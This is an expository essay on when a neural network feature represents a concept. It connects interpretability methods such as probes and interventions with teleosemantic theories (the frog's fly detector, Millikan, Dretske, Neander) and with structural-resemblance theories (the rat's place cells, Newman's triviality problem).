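# When does a neural network feature represent a concept? Teleosemantic and resemblance-based accounts

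## What it means to say that a network feature represents a concept

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. They often claim that part of a network represents something, for example that a neuron represents dog snouts or that a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge. They rely on such claims when they look for the cause of an error or try to change a model's behaviour by changing one part of it. Philosophers of mind have argued since at least the 1980s about what makes such a claim true of a brain. Two kinds of answer, teleosemantic and resemblance-based accounts, are also relevant to artificial networks.

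"Concept" here means only the property, object or category that the researcher's label names. Saying that a unit represents dogs does not imply that the network thinks about dogs or understands what they are. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models have representations but leaves open whether they think or understand.

### Activations, features, probes and interventions

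A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, a thousand numbers specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so every input corresponds to a point in each layer's activation space.

After "The man with the children", a language model, which is a network that predicts the next word of a text, should assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are", because the subject, "man", is singular. Suppose that a middle layer with only two dimensions produces the activation vector (2, 1) for this text. A researcher collects such vectors for many sentences, labels each sentence's subject as singular or plural, and trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict the label from the vector. The probe learns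 the direction (0.6, 0.8). Sentences with singular subjects score above zero along this direction, and sentences with plural subjects score below zero. The example scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The direction is a feature, an internal unit that the researcher pairs with a property. A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector, can also be a feature.

An intervention deliberately changes an activation and then lets the later layers compute as usual. Subtracting twice the direction from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. If the model now gives "is" and "are" equal probability, the feature was contributing to the prediction. If the output doesn't change, either the later layers don't use the pattern that the probe found or another part of the network has compensated for its removal.

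### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the example, the vehicle is a direction in activation space and the content, if the researcher is right, is that the subject is singular. Researchers often use the word "feature" for both, and Iwan Williams (2024) collected passages that do so in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which treats features as parts of the network, but they also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are parts of the image. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for things in the input, such as the colour red, but also applied it to curve detectors, which are parts of a network.

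Recent papers still use "feature" in different ways. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of a layer's activation space and leave open whether any given feature means anything. Yetman uses the word for what a state represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it for the variables in a model's computation and later for aspects of the input data. It is safest to use "feature" for the vehicle and "property" for what the vehicle is supposed to represent.

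Distinguishing vehicles from their contents separates different research questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) gives examples. One question about content is whether a language model learns to represent facts about real things or only how words occur together. A question about vehicles is whether they are found in single neurons or in directions that run across many. Neither inquiry provides a theory of content, which would explain why a vehicle has the content it does, for example why a vector represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

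In machine learning, "representation" often means any intermediate activation, and in that sense every network trivially has representations. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, consider this usage fine for engineering. They object to using it to draw conclusions about what models represent in the stronger sense, where a state is about something and can be wrong about it.

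### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest theory of content would be that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers about temperature; these are the stock examples, and Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), point out how naturally the idea fits the practice of probing. The usual measure is mutual information,

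I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property, h the activation, and H the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the activation allows a correct call nine times in ten, whichever the number, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activation carries about 0.53 bits about the subject's number. In its strong form the assumption behind probing, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) puts it, is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict the property from the model's activations.

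If carrying information about something were enough to represent it, far too many things would count as representations. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes the standard objection that correlations are easy to come by. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody would call it a map of the ink supply. Mutual information is also symmetric, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, whereas representation runs one way.

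Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is more fundamental, and Landau and Keren apply it to machine learning. Suppose a detector fires when a dog is in view, but sometimes also fires for a horse in bad light. Intuitively, it represents dogs and has misclassified the horse. But if it represents whatever reliably makes it fire, then it represents "dog or horse in bad light", and its response to the horse is correct. By the same reasoning, any other mistake the detector regularly makes would also count as a correct response.

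If the detector fires for ninety-five dogs and five badly lit horses, "dog" fits ninety-five of the firings, but "dog or badly lit horse" fits all hundred. Choosing the content that correlates most strongly with the firings therefore selects the disjunction, and the horses don't count as errors. Defining content as what sets the detector off in good conditions is not enough either, unless good conditions can be defined without relying on whether the detector identifies dogs correctly.

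A similar difficulty is explaining why the detector represents the dog and not something else in the chain of causes, such as the pixels. A dog reflects light, the light makes a pattern of pixels, early layers respond to edges in the pixels, and eventually the detector fires. The detector correlates with every link in this chain, but more closely with the links near it than with the dog, since a realistic enough stuffed dog produces the same pixels. The chain is longer for a language model, because Paris affects the model only through what people have written about Paris and the pieces of text the model takes in.

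Correlation does not account for misrepresentation, in which a vehicle is present but its content does not hold. Some notions of information rule misrepresentation out. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. A theory that equated content with information in that sense would make every representation true. The speakers in a forum dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raise the further case of Santa Claus, where there is nothing for a thought to correlate with.

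### Harding's three criteria

The most careful attempt to turn these demands into experiments is by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits a network at some layer into the part that produces an activation and the downstream part that turns the activation into an output. She then asks when the layer's pattern of activations, over all the inputs of a task, represents a property. Her three criteria are these:

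- **Information:** the activations bear information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Researchers test whether activations carry information about a property by training a probe to predict the property from them. The probe succeeds if its average error on inputs outside its training set falls below a threshold. Its expected cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error, is never smaller than the conditional entropy H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the mutual information is high. But a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself from whatever information about the input remains in the activations. Researchers therefore keep probes small or linear, and check that a probe of the same design fails when trained on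 shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them.

To test whether a model uses a feature, Harding describes an "ablate" intervention. It must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while a "control" condition requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions as before. Without this control, a researcher might disrupt the model's parse of the whole sentence and attribute the effect to the singular–plural feature. The output must then get worse in an expected way. If the probability of "is" falls from 99 to 50 per cent and that of "are" rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the feature carried grammatical number. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output has changed but it still favours the singular as strongly as before.

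Harding tests for misrepresentation with a "correct" intervention. In her invented example, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher pushes the activation towards "noun", again holding other properties steady. If the suspicion is right, the model should then assign the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If the layer held no information about parts of speech, there would be nothing to correct.

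Actual experiments only approximate these interventions. One common method, iterative null space projection, repeats the subtraction from the two-number example. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Non-linear probes can still recover the property afterwards, and the removal may disturb other properties, so Harding counts the method as a rough version of "ablate" and therefore treats evidence for representation as a matter of degree. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about wording. They hold that a good probe for refusal, a model's declining of a request, justifies saying that refusal is decodable from the layer, and that a successful intervention justifies saying that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

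Yetman accepts most of this but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants misrepresentation to help explain failure, but Yetman argues that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A driver who reads an accurate map upside down will fail reliably, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that has only the highways right. This seems correct, and it is a good reason not to infer misrepresentation from poor performance alone. It is a weaker reason to drop the criterion, because the second example works only if the map is wrong about the other streets, and a theory of content has to explain what makes it wrong.

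### What the criteria leave open

Suppose that a feature passes all three tests for the number of the subject. In most English sentences the subject is also the first noun, so the feature will probably do well on the tests for "number of the first noun" too. Harding suggests running the experiment on inputs where such properties differ. In "Behind the cars the man", for example, the subject is singular and the first noun is plural. Suppose that on this input the feature scores below zero, which indicates plural, and the model predicts "are".

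There are two ways to describe this. The feature may represent the number of the subject and get it wrong, or it may correctly represent the number of the first noun, with later layers relying on a poor rule. Pushing the activation towards "singular" improves the output on either description. The feature follows the first noun more closely, but that doesn't decide between them, because the same reasoning would make the dog detector a detector of dogs and badly lit horses. The experiment shows what the feature responds to. Whether a response is a mistake depends on a standard of correctness, which Harding gets by stipulating the task that the network is performing. Where properties cannot be separated at all, she allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. She presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of content and acknowledges that they do little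 to settle such cases.

According to teleosemantics, a feature represents what it, or the system that produces and uses it, has the function of dealing with, and past selection or training determines that function. If a dog detector activates for a horse in bad light, this counts as an error because the detector exists as a result of how it responded to dogs.

Resemblance-based accounts hold that a set of internal states represents a domain when relations among the states match relations among the things in the domain. A single state gets its content from its place in this pattern, and it misrepresents something when that place doesn't match the thing's place in the domain.

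## The frog's fly detector: content from function

The standard test case for teleosemantics is a frog catching flies. When a small dark object moves across the visual field of *Rana pipiens*, a North American frog, its visual system enters a particular state and it shoots out its tongue at the object. In a pond these objects are often flies, so the frog often gets a meal. The frog may well also snap at a passing air-gun pellet.

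The vehicle is R, the state between the frog's eye and its tongue. Its content might be that there is a fly at a certain place, that there is food there, or only that something small, dark and moving is there. R misrepresented the pellet if it represents food, but was accurate if it represents small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog was just unlucky. Counting the things that set R off can't settle which content it has, because of the disjunction problem. Teleosemanticists look instead at what states like R did for the frog's ancestors.

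### Functions and failures

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is historical. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners to survive and reproduce, and that is why there are hearts today. The noise contributed nothing. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a general definition of what she calls a proper function. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing F if one of these conditions holds:

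- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the properties it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
- It is the product of a device that has the function of doing F and that normally does F by making items of this sort.

An item can therefore have a function even if nothing quite like it existed before. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of a chameleon, whose skin rearranges its pigment to match the surroundings. A particular pattern of colours may be new, but the mechanism that made it has the function of hiding the animal from predators, and the pattern inherits that function. Representations need inherited functions too, because a person can form a belief that nobody has held before, such as Millikan's example that persimmons cure mumps.

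Karen Neander defined function more narrowly for physiology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, she held that a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, including through relatives (their inclusive fitness), and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

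On both definitions, an item can fail to do what it is for. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function because the function depends on what ancestral hearts did. Robert Cummins's rival definition, which defines a part's function as what it can contribute to a larger system, has trouble with this case. It also implies that clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although Millikan points out that clouds have no purpose. A detector can likewise fail, either by not responding to what it is supposed to detect or by responding when that is absent.

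A trait can even have a function that it usually fails to perform. Most reflexive blinks keep nothing out of the eye, and nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg. Blinking still has the function of protecting the eye, because the few successes explain why animals blink.

These definitions don't rely on anyone's intentions, which is essential because intentions themselves have contents, and a theory of content that relied on them would presuppose what it has to explain. The relevant history can be recent. Penguins' forelimbs originally evolved for flight, but some philosophers count only recent selection, so on their view a flipper doesn't have the function of flying. Many teleosemanticists also accept learning as a kind of selection. They can't easily accept function without any history, so if an exact duplicate of an animal formed by chance, its parts would have no functions.

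### Why the frog's state has several candidate contents

The simplest way to derive a state's content from its function is to say that the state represents whatever had to be the case for the animal's ancestors to benefit from it. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, calls this basic teleosemantics and adds one restriction. R belongs to a family of states, one for each place where the frog might strike, and each member must represent a different condition. This excludes oxygen from R's content, because the frog's ancestors needed oxygen to benefit from any member of the family.

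Basic teleosemantics also handles the pellet case, at least partly. Some ancestral frogs may have snapped at inedible things, but doing so never helped them survive, so it doesn't help explain why frogs have R. "Food or pellet" is therefore not a candidate for R's content, even though it might accurately describe what triggers R.

Neander observed that the remaining candidates form a chain in which each step is a means to the next. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food, which helps it survive. A full explanation of why frogs have R includes every link, so it does not settle which one is R's content. Contents are called "low" if they are near the start of the chain, close to what triggers the state, and "high" if they are near the end, close to the benefit.

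Jerry Fodor pressed the objection by imagining a pond in which all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at one then always snaps at the other, so either description of the detector's function explains the frogs' success. The problem doesn't depend on this unrealistic assumption. Suppose a change in haemoglobin lets some antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, eat richer grass and resist disease better. Natural selection favours the new haemoglobin for the whole sequence of effects. In the frog's case, the sequence includes both the look of the prey and its food value, whether or not the two always go together.

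Hoverflies have a similar chain, and its first link is unusually precise. Males hover in one spot and dart after passing females, but they also chase pebbles and distant birds. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes the details from the biologists Collett and Land. The male doesn't turn towards the target. He turns so as to intercept it, by an angle of

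turn = θ − ω/10 ± 180°,

where θ is how far the target's image lies from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and ω is how fast the image is moving, in degrees per second. If the image is 30 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees per second, he turns by 30 − 10 − 180 = −160 degrees, that is, 160 degrees in the opposite direction. The rule works for females because they are all about the same size, so that he first sees them from about 0.7 metres away, and because they cruise at about 8 metres per second. Males inherited the mechanism partly because it made their ancestors follow this rule, and following the rule mattered because it brought them to females. Its function therefore includes something about moving spots on the retina as well as something about mates.

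Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's way of describing the choice. Suppose that R occurs a hundred times, that something small, dark and moving is present on ninety-eight of those occasions, and that it is edible on seventy. R is true ninety-eight times if it has the low content and only seventy times if it has the high content, but each time the high content is true, the frog can get a meal. The low content therefore maximises the probability that R is true when it occurs, while the high content maximises the expected benefit of a true R. Natural selection doesn't determine which of these quantities content should maximise, so each version of teleosemantics needs its own principle for choosing.

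### Dretske: the function of indicating

Fred Dretske's version, known as indicator semantics, starts from information. For Dretske, a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given certain background circumstances, the state's occurrence makes the condition's probability one. He proposes that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can have this function and still fail to perform it, as when a fuel gauge sticks at "full".

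In an animal that learns, the function comes from how the state comes to influence behaviour. Suppose a state in a pigeon's brain occurs when a red light is on, and at first has no effect on pecking. An experimenter rewards the pigeon with grain for pecking while the light is red, and after some training the state causes pecking. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises Dretske's account, the state has come to cause pecking because it indicates that the light is red, and indicating this is now its function. If the state later occurs under a white light, the pigeon misrepresents the light as red.

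Dretske saw that such functions could be indeterminate. His example was a type of ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and the magnets align with the earth's magnetic field, directing the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Past selection supports both descriptions, because the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the field.

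A second sense would not settle what the bacteria's internal state represents. If they could also find the sediment by its darkness, the state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske argued in 1986 that an animal's internal states have determinate content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Then there is no fixed list of nearby signs for the state to indicate, and the distant condition is what all the signs have in common. Philosophers dispute whether learning solves the problem.

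The frog's R therefore has no determinate content. The frog presumably inherits its way of detecting prey and doesn't learn new ones, so nothing makes R represent the fly rather than the light on the retina. That may be tolerable for a frog, and surely is for bacteria, but the same reasoning applies to any innate perceptual system, including those of animals that seem to perceive objects rather than patterns of light. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, while keeping it for content that explains behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dropping it generally brings back the original question of how an innate detector can represent anything at a distance.

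The certainty requirement is also awkward. If a few of the small dark things in ancestral ponds were specks of mud, R never made it certain that a fly was present unless the background circumstances ruled out mud. Choosing those circumstances so that R counts as a fly detector would be circular.

### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Millikan drops the requirement that a representation ever guaranteed its content. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When there is danger, a beaver (the producer) splashes the water with its tail, and other beavers (the consumers) dive. Splashing spread because it helped beavers often enough, and it helped in this way only when danger was present. A splash therefore represents danger at that time and place, even if many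 splashes are false alarms.

In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau (2016) states the idea generally. Suppose a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. B is the strike, E is getting food, and C is the presence of food where the tongue will land. R therefore represents frog food, and it misrepresents the pellet.

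The theory also excludes the light and the retinal image as contents, because neither of them feeds a frog. It can also explain how a state can be wrong most of the time. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they respond to the eagle call by looking up. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. An unnecessary glance does little harm, whereas missing an eagle may get a monkey killed, so natural selection could favour an alarm that is easily set off. The call still represents eagles, because it benefited the monkeys only when an eagle was there.

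However, the consumer seems to need too many conditions to be met. A frog gains nothing from eating a fly that gives it a fatal infection, or from striking at a healthy fly while a crow is waiting beside it. So R ought to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby, and so on without end. Neander made the same point about hoverflies. If only chases that led to offspring explain the male's behaviour, he misrepresents a female who is infertile or whom a bat is about to eat.

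Millikan answers that R could have such a specific content only if the producer had the function of making states that corresponded to it, which would require signs of infection or of crows that the frog's eyes could pick up. Martínez replies that producers can in general detect these conditions, in the relevant sense of "detect". Either way, Millikan's answer makes content depend partly on the producer, and so loses some of the simplicity of looking only at the consumer. Millikan denies that she ever meant the consumer alone to determine content.

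Papineau proposes another restriction, based on a comparison with the heart. The heart's specific function is to pump, since its failure to deliver oxygen may be due to the lungs. Similarly, he argues, the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, and other systems are responsible for what happens afterwards. But Bergman asks why its function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, given that the frog has no other system for keeping poisonous ones out of its mouth. I don't see an answer to this in the comparison with the heart, because there another system, the lungs, does have the job of supplying oxygen.

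### Representations that describe and direct

So far we have treated the frog's state, R, only as a report. But R also triggers a strike, and Millikan thinks that in simple cases a single representation is both a report and a command. She starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be an inventory or a shopping list. When the list doesn't match the bag, the error is in the list if it is an inventory (a descriptive representation) and in the bag's contents if it is a shopping list (a directive one). For Millikan, a directive representation has the function of getting its users to bring about what it represents. The content of a descriptive one is a condition that must hold for its users to do their jobs in the way that selection favoured.

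Some representations are both descriptive and directive. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her plainest example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has the directive content "come here now and eat". It can benefit them only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "here's food now". A single call carries both contents and produces a single response. A bee's dance likewise represents both where the nectar is and where to fly.

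The call leads the chick straight to walking, without any inference. This makes it different from a belief and a desire joined together, because a belief that there is food over there does nothing for an animal until a form of inference combines it with a desire to eat. Millikan therefore considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than either pure descriptions or pure directions. She suggests that people have them too, in sentences such as "No Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers", and probably in intentions, which both guide what people do and let them plan around what they will do.

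The frog's R fits the pattern well because it seems to lead directly to the strike. On Millikan's principles, it therefore has both a descriptive content, that food is at a certain place, and a directive content, to strike there. The indeterminacy is about the descriptive content, which could be "food is there" or "something small, dark and moving is there". The directive content doesn't add to this indeterminacy, because "strike there" isn't an alternative to either description.

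### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander thought it odd to say that a healthy frog is in error when its visual system has done exactly what it evolved to do. Millikan's eyeblink example partly answers this, since a reflex can fail to protect the eye without malfunctioning. But Neander had a more important reason for focusing on the system that produces the representation. Scientific theories of vision explain how an animal gets from the light on its retina to the surface features of things, and only then to properties such as being edible. If R represents only food, the explanation is missing its earlier steps.

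On her causal-informational theory, a sensory state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. To respond to a property is to be causally sensitive to it, and natural selection can favour a system for that sensitivity only if the system has it. Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement. They have never responded to nutritional value, so they can't have the function of doing so. R therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it does not misrepresent the pellet when the frog strikes at it.

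Error is still possible, though rarer. R would be false if something large and looming set it off. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain involved in this processing, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander's theory counts those cases as misrepresentation. The theory also keeps infected flies and waiting crows out of R's content, because the frog's visual system is not sensitive to either.

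The theory must also explain why R represents a moving object rather than the light from it, since R responds to both. Neander adds a condition for such cases. If selection favoured a system for responding both to an object and to something nearer to the state in the causal chain, the state represents the object provided that responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. The frog's visual system meets this condition because it responds to light in order to respond to objects.

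Critics have questioned whether this condition is consistent with the rest of the theory, and others think it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. Requiring a causal response is also a problem when an animal estimates distance from cues that correlate with distance but aren't effects of it. The theory covers only perception. Thoughts about tomorrow, for example, aren't caused by tomorrow, so Neander needs a further account of how a creature gets from sensory contents to concepts in general.

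An invented case by Paul Pietroski shows how far apart the two theories are. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state in response to red. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection spreads the mutation only because it keeps them away from the snorf. For Millikan, the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this incredible, since a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. He thinks the state represents red, which Neander's theory also implies. Millikan accepts the odd-sounding result and insists that a state need not represent what causes it. She says a tortoise can represent food, although nutritiousness is invisible.

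### Accepting some indeterminacy

Nicholas Agar and Martínez propose compromises. Agar gives the frog the combined content "small, dark, moving frog food", and Martínez argues for something close to "fly", because belonging to a natural kind explains why the look and the food value go together. Bergman responds that it is a mistake to search for a single content. He thinks R's content is indeterminate between the links of the chain, and that basic teleosemantics was right not to narrow it further.

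Bergman thinks that R is indeterminate only in a limited way, and not so much that it could mean anything, which would be fatal. The word "bald" is similar. It has no exact boundary, but people use it without difficulty because it clearly applies to some heads and clearly doesn't apply to others. On every candidate content, R is true if an edible fly is in front of the frog and false if nothing is there. The candidates differ only on cases such as the pellet, and none of them is about something unrelated, such as helicopters.

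Bergman's positive argument is that philosophers have never agreed on what the frog represents, even before they start building theories. Some expect the content to make sense of the animal's behaviour, which favours food as the content, while others expect it to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours small, dark, moving things. Bergman concludes that both groups identify real contents. He thinks R has several, each with its own use in explanation, and that the dispute over which of them is *the* content is verbal.

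The disagreement is only modest evidence for this, because philosophers' judgements about frogs may follow from the theories they already hold. The proposal also leaves no single answer to whether the frog makes a mistake when it strikes at the pellet, since one of R's two contents is then true and the other false. A biologist can deal with this by specifying which content is meant, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who wants teleosemantics to provide a standard of correctness.

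Bergman does not expect the indeterminacy to affect human beliefs. Beliefs take part in inferences, and he argues that even basic teleosemantics gives determinate contents to states that do. This argument does not apply to a state like R, which triggers a response without any inference.

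## The rat's map of places: content from structural resemblance

The frog's R is a single state that leads directly to a single response. Resemblance-based accounts usually start from a large group of states, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, which is a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell fires most when the rat is in one part of a familiar environment. One cell may fire at the entrance to a maze and another at the first turn.

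A single place cell is much like the frog's detector, and a theory based on function could treat it the same way. Resemblance theorists are more interested in how the cells affect each other. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so they often fire together or in quick succession, while cells for distant places do not. This pattern of joint firing, or co-activation, therefore matches the pattern of distances in the maze. Resemblance theorists hold that the cells represent the maze at least partly because of this match.

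### From likeness to shared structure

The idea that a picture represents something by being like it is old, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known objections to it. Likeness is symmetric, so the Duke of Wellington is as much like his portrait as the portrait is like him, but he doesn't represent the portrait. Everything is perfectly like itself, yet things rarely represent themselves. Likeness is also far too common, since cars from the same assembly line are nearly identical but none of them is a picture of the others.

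Robert Cummins also objected that if a brain state had to share the properties of what it represents, a person could represent a red ball only by having something red and round in their head. A place cell, for example, shares no more properties with the corner of a maze than a liver cell does.

Resemblance theorists avoid this difficulty by comparing relations instead of properties. Roger Shepard called this kind of match a "second-order" isomorphism, and Isaac (2019), *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, describes one of his experiments. People looked at two pictures and judged whether they showed the same three-dimensional object from different angles. The time they took increased linearly with the angle between the two views. The durations of a mental process therefore matched a set of angles, although nothing in the brain needs to rotate. Similarly, Camp (2021), *Representation in Cognitive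 Function by Nicholas Shea*, points out that the place cells for neighbouring places are not neighbours in the brain. The relation between the cells that matches distance in the maze is co-activation, not physical distance.

Goodman's own objections still apply, because shared structure can be symmetric too, so that the maze matches the cells just as the cells match the maze. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie reply that representation involves a third party, the system that uses the vehicle. A rat uses its place cells to get around the maze, not the maze to learn about its place cells. This is a good reply to Goodman, but it means resemblance can be only one part of a theory of content.

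### What a structural correspondence is

Suppose that a relation R holds between some internal states and a relation R′ holds between some external items. A structural correspondence is a function f that assigns an external item to each internal state so that, for any two states a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if R′(f(a), f(b)).

Artiga gives essentially this definition in *Understanding Structural Representations*. In the rat, f assigns each cell the place where it fires most, R holds between cells that tend to activate each other, and R′ holds between places that are near each other. The definition then requires that two cells tend to activate each other exactly when their places are near each other.

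Philosophers use several terms for correspondences of different strictness:

- An **isomorphism** pairs every state with a different item and leaves no item out, so there are equally many of each.
- A **homomorphism** preserves relations without needing this one-to-one pairing. If a rat has several cells for the same corner, the match can be a homomorphism but not an isomorphism. Some definitions also require preservation in only one direction, so that R(a, b) guarantees R′(f(a), f(b)) but not the reverse.
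- A **graded similarity** compares how far apart the states are with how far apart the items are, and can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

Brains are noisy, so graded similarity is usually the realistic option. Suppose three places, A, B and C, lie along a corridor, with A 1 metre from B, B 2 metres from C, and A 3 metres from C. Activity takes 10 milliseconds to pass from A's cell to B's, 22 from B's to C's and 29 from A's to C's. The times increase with the distances, though not in exact proportion, and the correlation between times and distances is about 0.99. If the last two times were swapped, the correlation would fall to about 0.62. *Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) generalises the formal definition along these lines, so that a correspondence can hold for only some of the items and only to some degree.

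A claim that two structures correspond is also incomplete unless it specifies which relations are preserved. Isaac compares the map of the London Underground, which preserves the connections between stations, with a topographic map, which preserves distances and changes in height.

### Newman's triviality problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a serious problem for claims about shared structure. Bertrand Russell had claimed that people can know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that, if nothing restricts which relations count, knowing the structure of a group of things amounts to knowing how many there are.

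If four cells fire at 2, 5, 9 and 14 spikes per second, there are 24 ways to pair them with four towns. If we rank the towns from south to north, with no ties, exactly one of these pairings assigns faster-firing cells to towns further north. Exactly one pairing also matches the towns' order by population, or any other ranking without ties, so some correspondence is certain to exist, whatever the cells are doing.

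The argument also works in reverse. Each of the 24 pairings preserves the ranking of the towns by their cells' firing rates. This ranking may have nothing to do with geography or population, but the definition doesn't exclude it. Hilary Putnam later used similar reasoning to argue that any physical system carries out any simple computation, if someone divides its behaviour into states in the right way.

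Fixing the relations in advance makes the problem less severe. Suppose the four towns lie along a single road, R′ relates towns that are next to each other, and R relates cells that activate each other. If the cells also form a chain, two of the 24 pairings match R to R′, one for each direction along the road. If instead one cell is linked to each of the other three, no pairing does, because no town has three neighbours.

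A match between small structures is weak evidence because it can easily arise by chance. Three links among four cells have 20 possible arrangements, and 12 of them form a chain. With nine links among ten cells, only about one arrangement in 490 is a chain. So a match that holds across many cells, for a relation chosen beforehand, is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Isaac accepts that a correspondence means little unless the structures exist independently of the comparison. In his example, the usual orders of the fractions and the whole numbers differ, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers, but this wouldn't show that the usual orders match. Isaac adds that there should be a reason to expect the correspondence, such as a mechanism that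 produces it. In the rat, a plausible mechanism is running, because a rat that runs from one place to the next activates the cells for both places in quick succession, which could strengthen the connection between those cells.

This excludes invented relations, but many real correspondences remain. A second maze with the same layout and the experimenter's floor plan both match the rat's place cells as well as the first maze does. If the cells represented everything whose structure they matched, they would represent the second maze and the floor plan too. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, for this sort of reason, theorists rarely treat correspondence as sufficient for representation.

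### How use narrows the correspondences

Most resemblance theorists agree that the system has to use the correspondence, but they disagree about what this involves. Chris Swoyer emphasised reasoning. Someone can trace a path on a street map, find that it crosses the river twice, and conclude that the walk will too. The map's structure lets its user work out facts about the city without going there.

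Cummins described internal processes that follow the same pattern as what they represent. When a calculator adds 2 and 3, a physical process leads from the states that stand for 2 and 3 to a state that stands for 5. For O'Brien and Opie, a system uses a vehicle when the vehicle changes how the system is disposed to behave towards particular things. These dispositions determine which domain the vehicles represent, and the correspondence then determines what each vehicle represents in that domain. On this view, the rat's cells represent its maze rather than the floor plan because they guide its behaviour in the maze.

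William Ramsey applied the idea to explanation in cognitive science, arguing that some theories can't explain how a system succeeds without treating one of its parts as a model that stands in for something else. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, worry that this argument is compatible with treating talk of representation as a convenient fiction. They propose that the similarity between an internal structure and its target is a cause of the system's success. If so, changing the degree of similarity should change how well the system performs.

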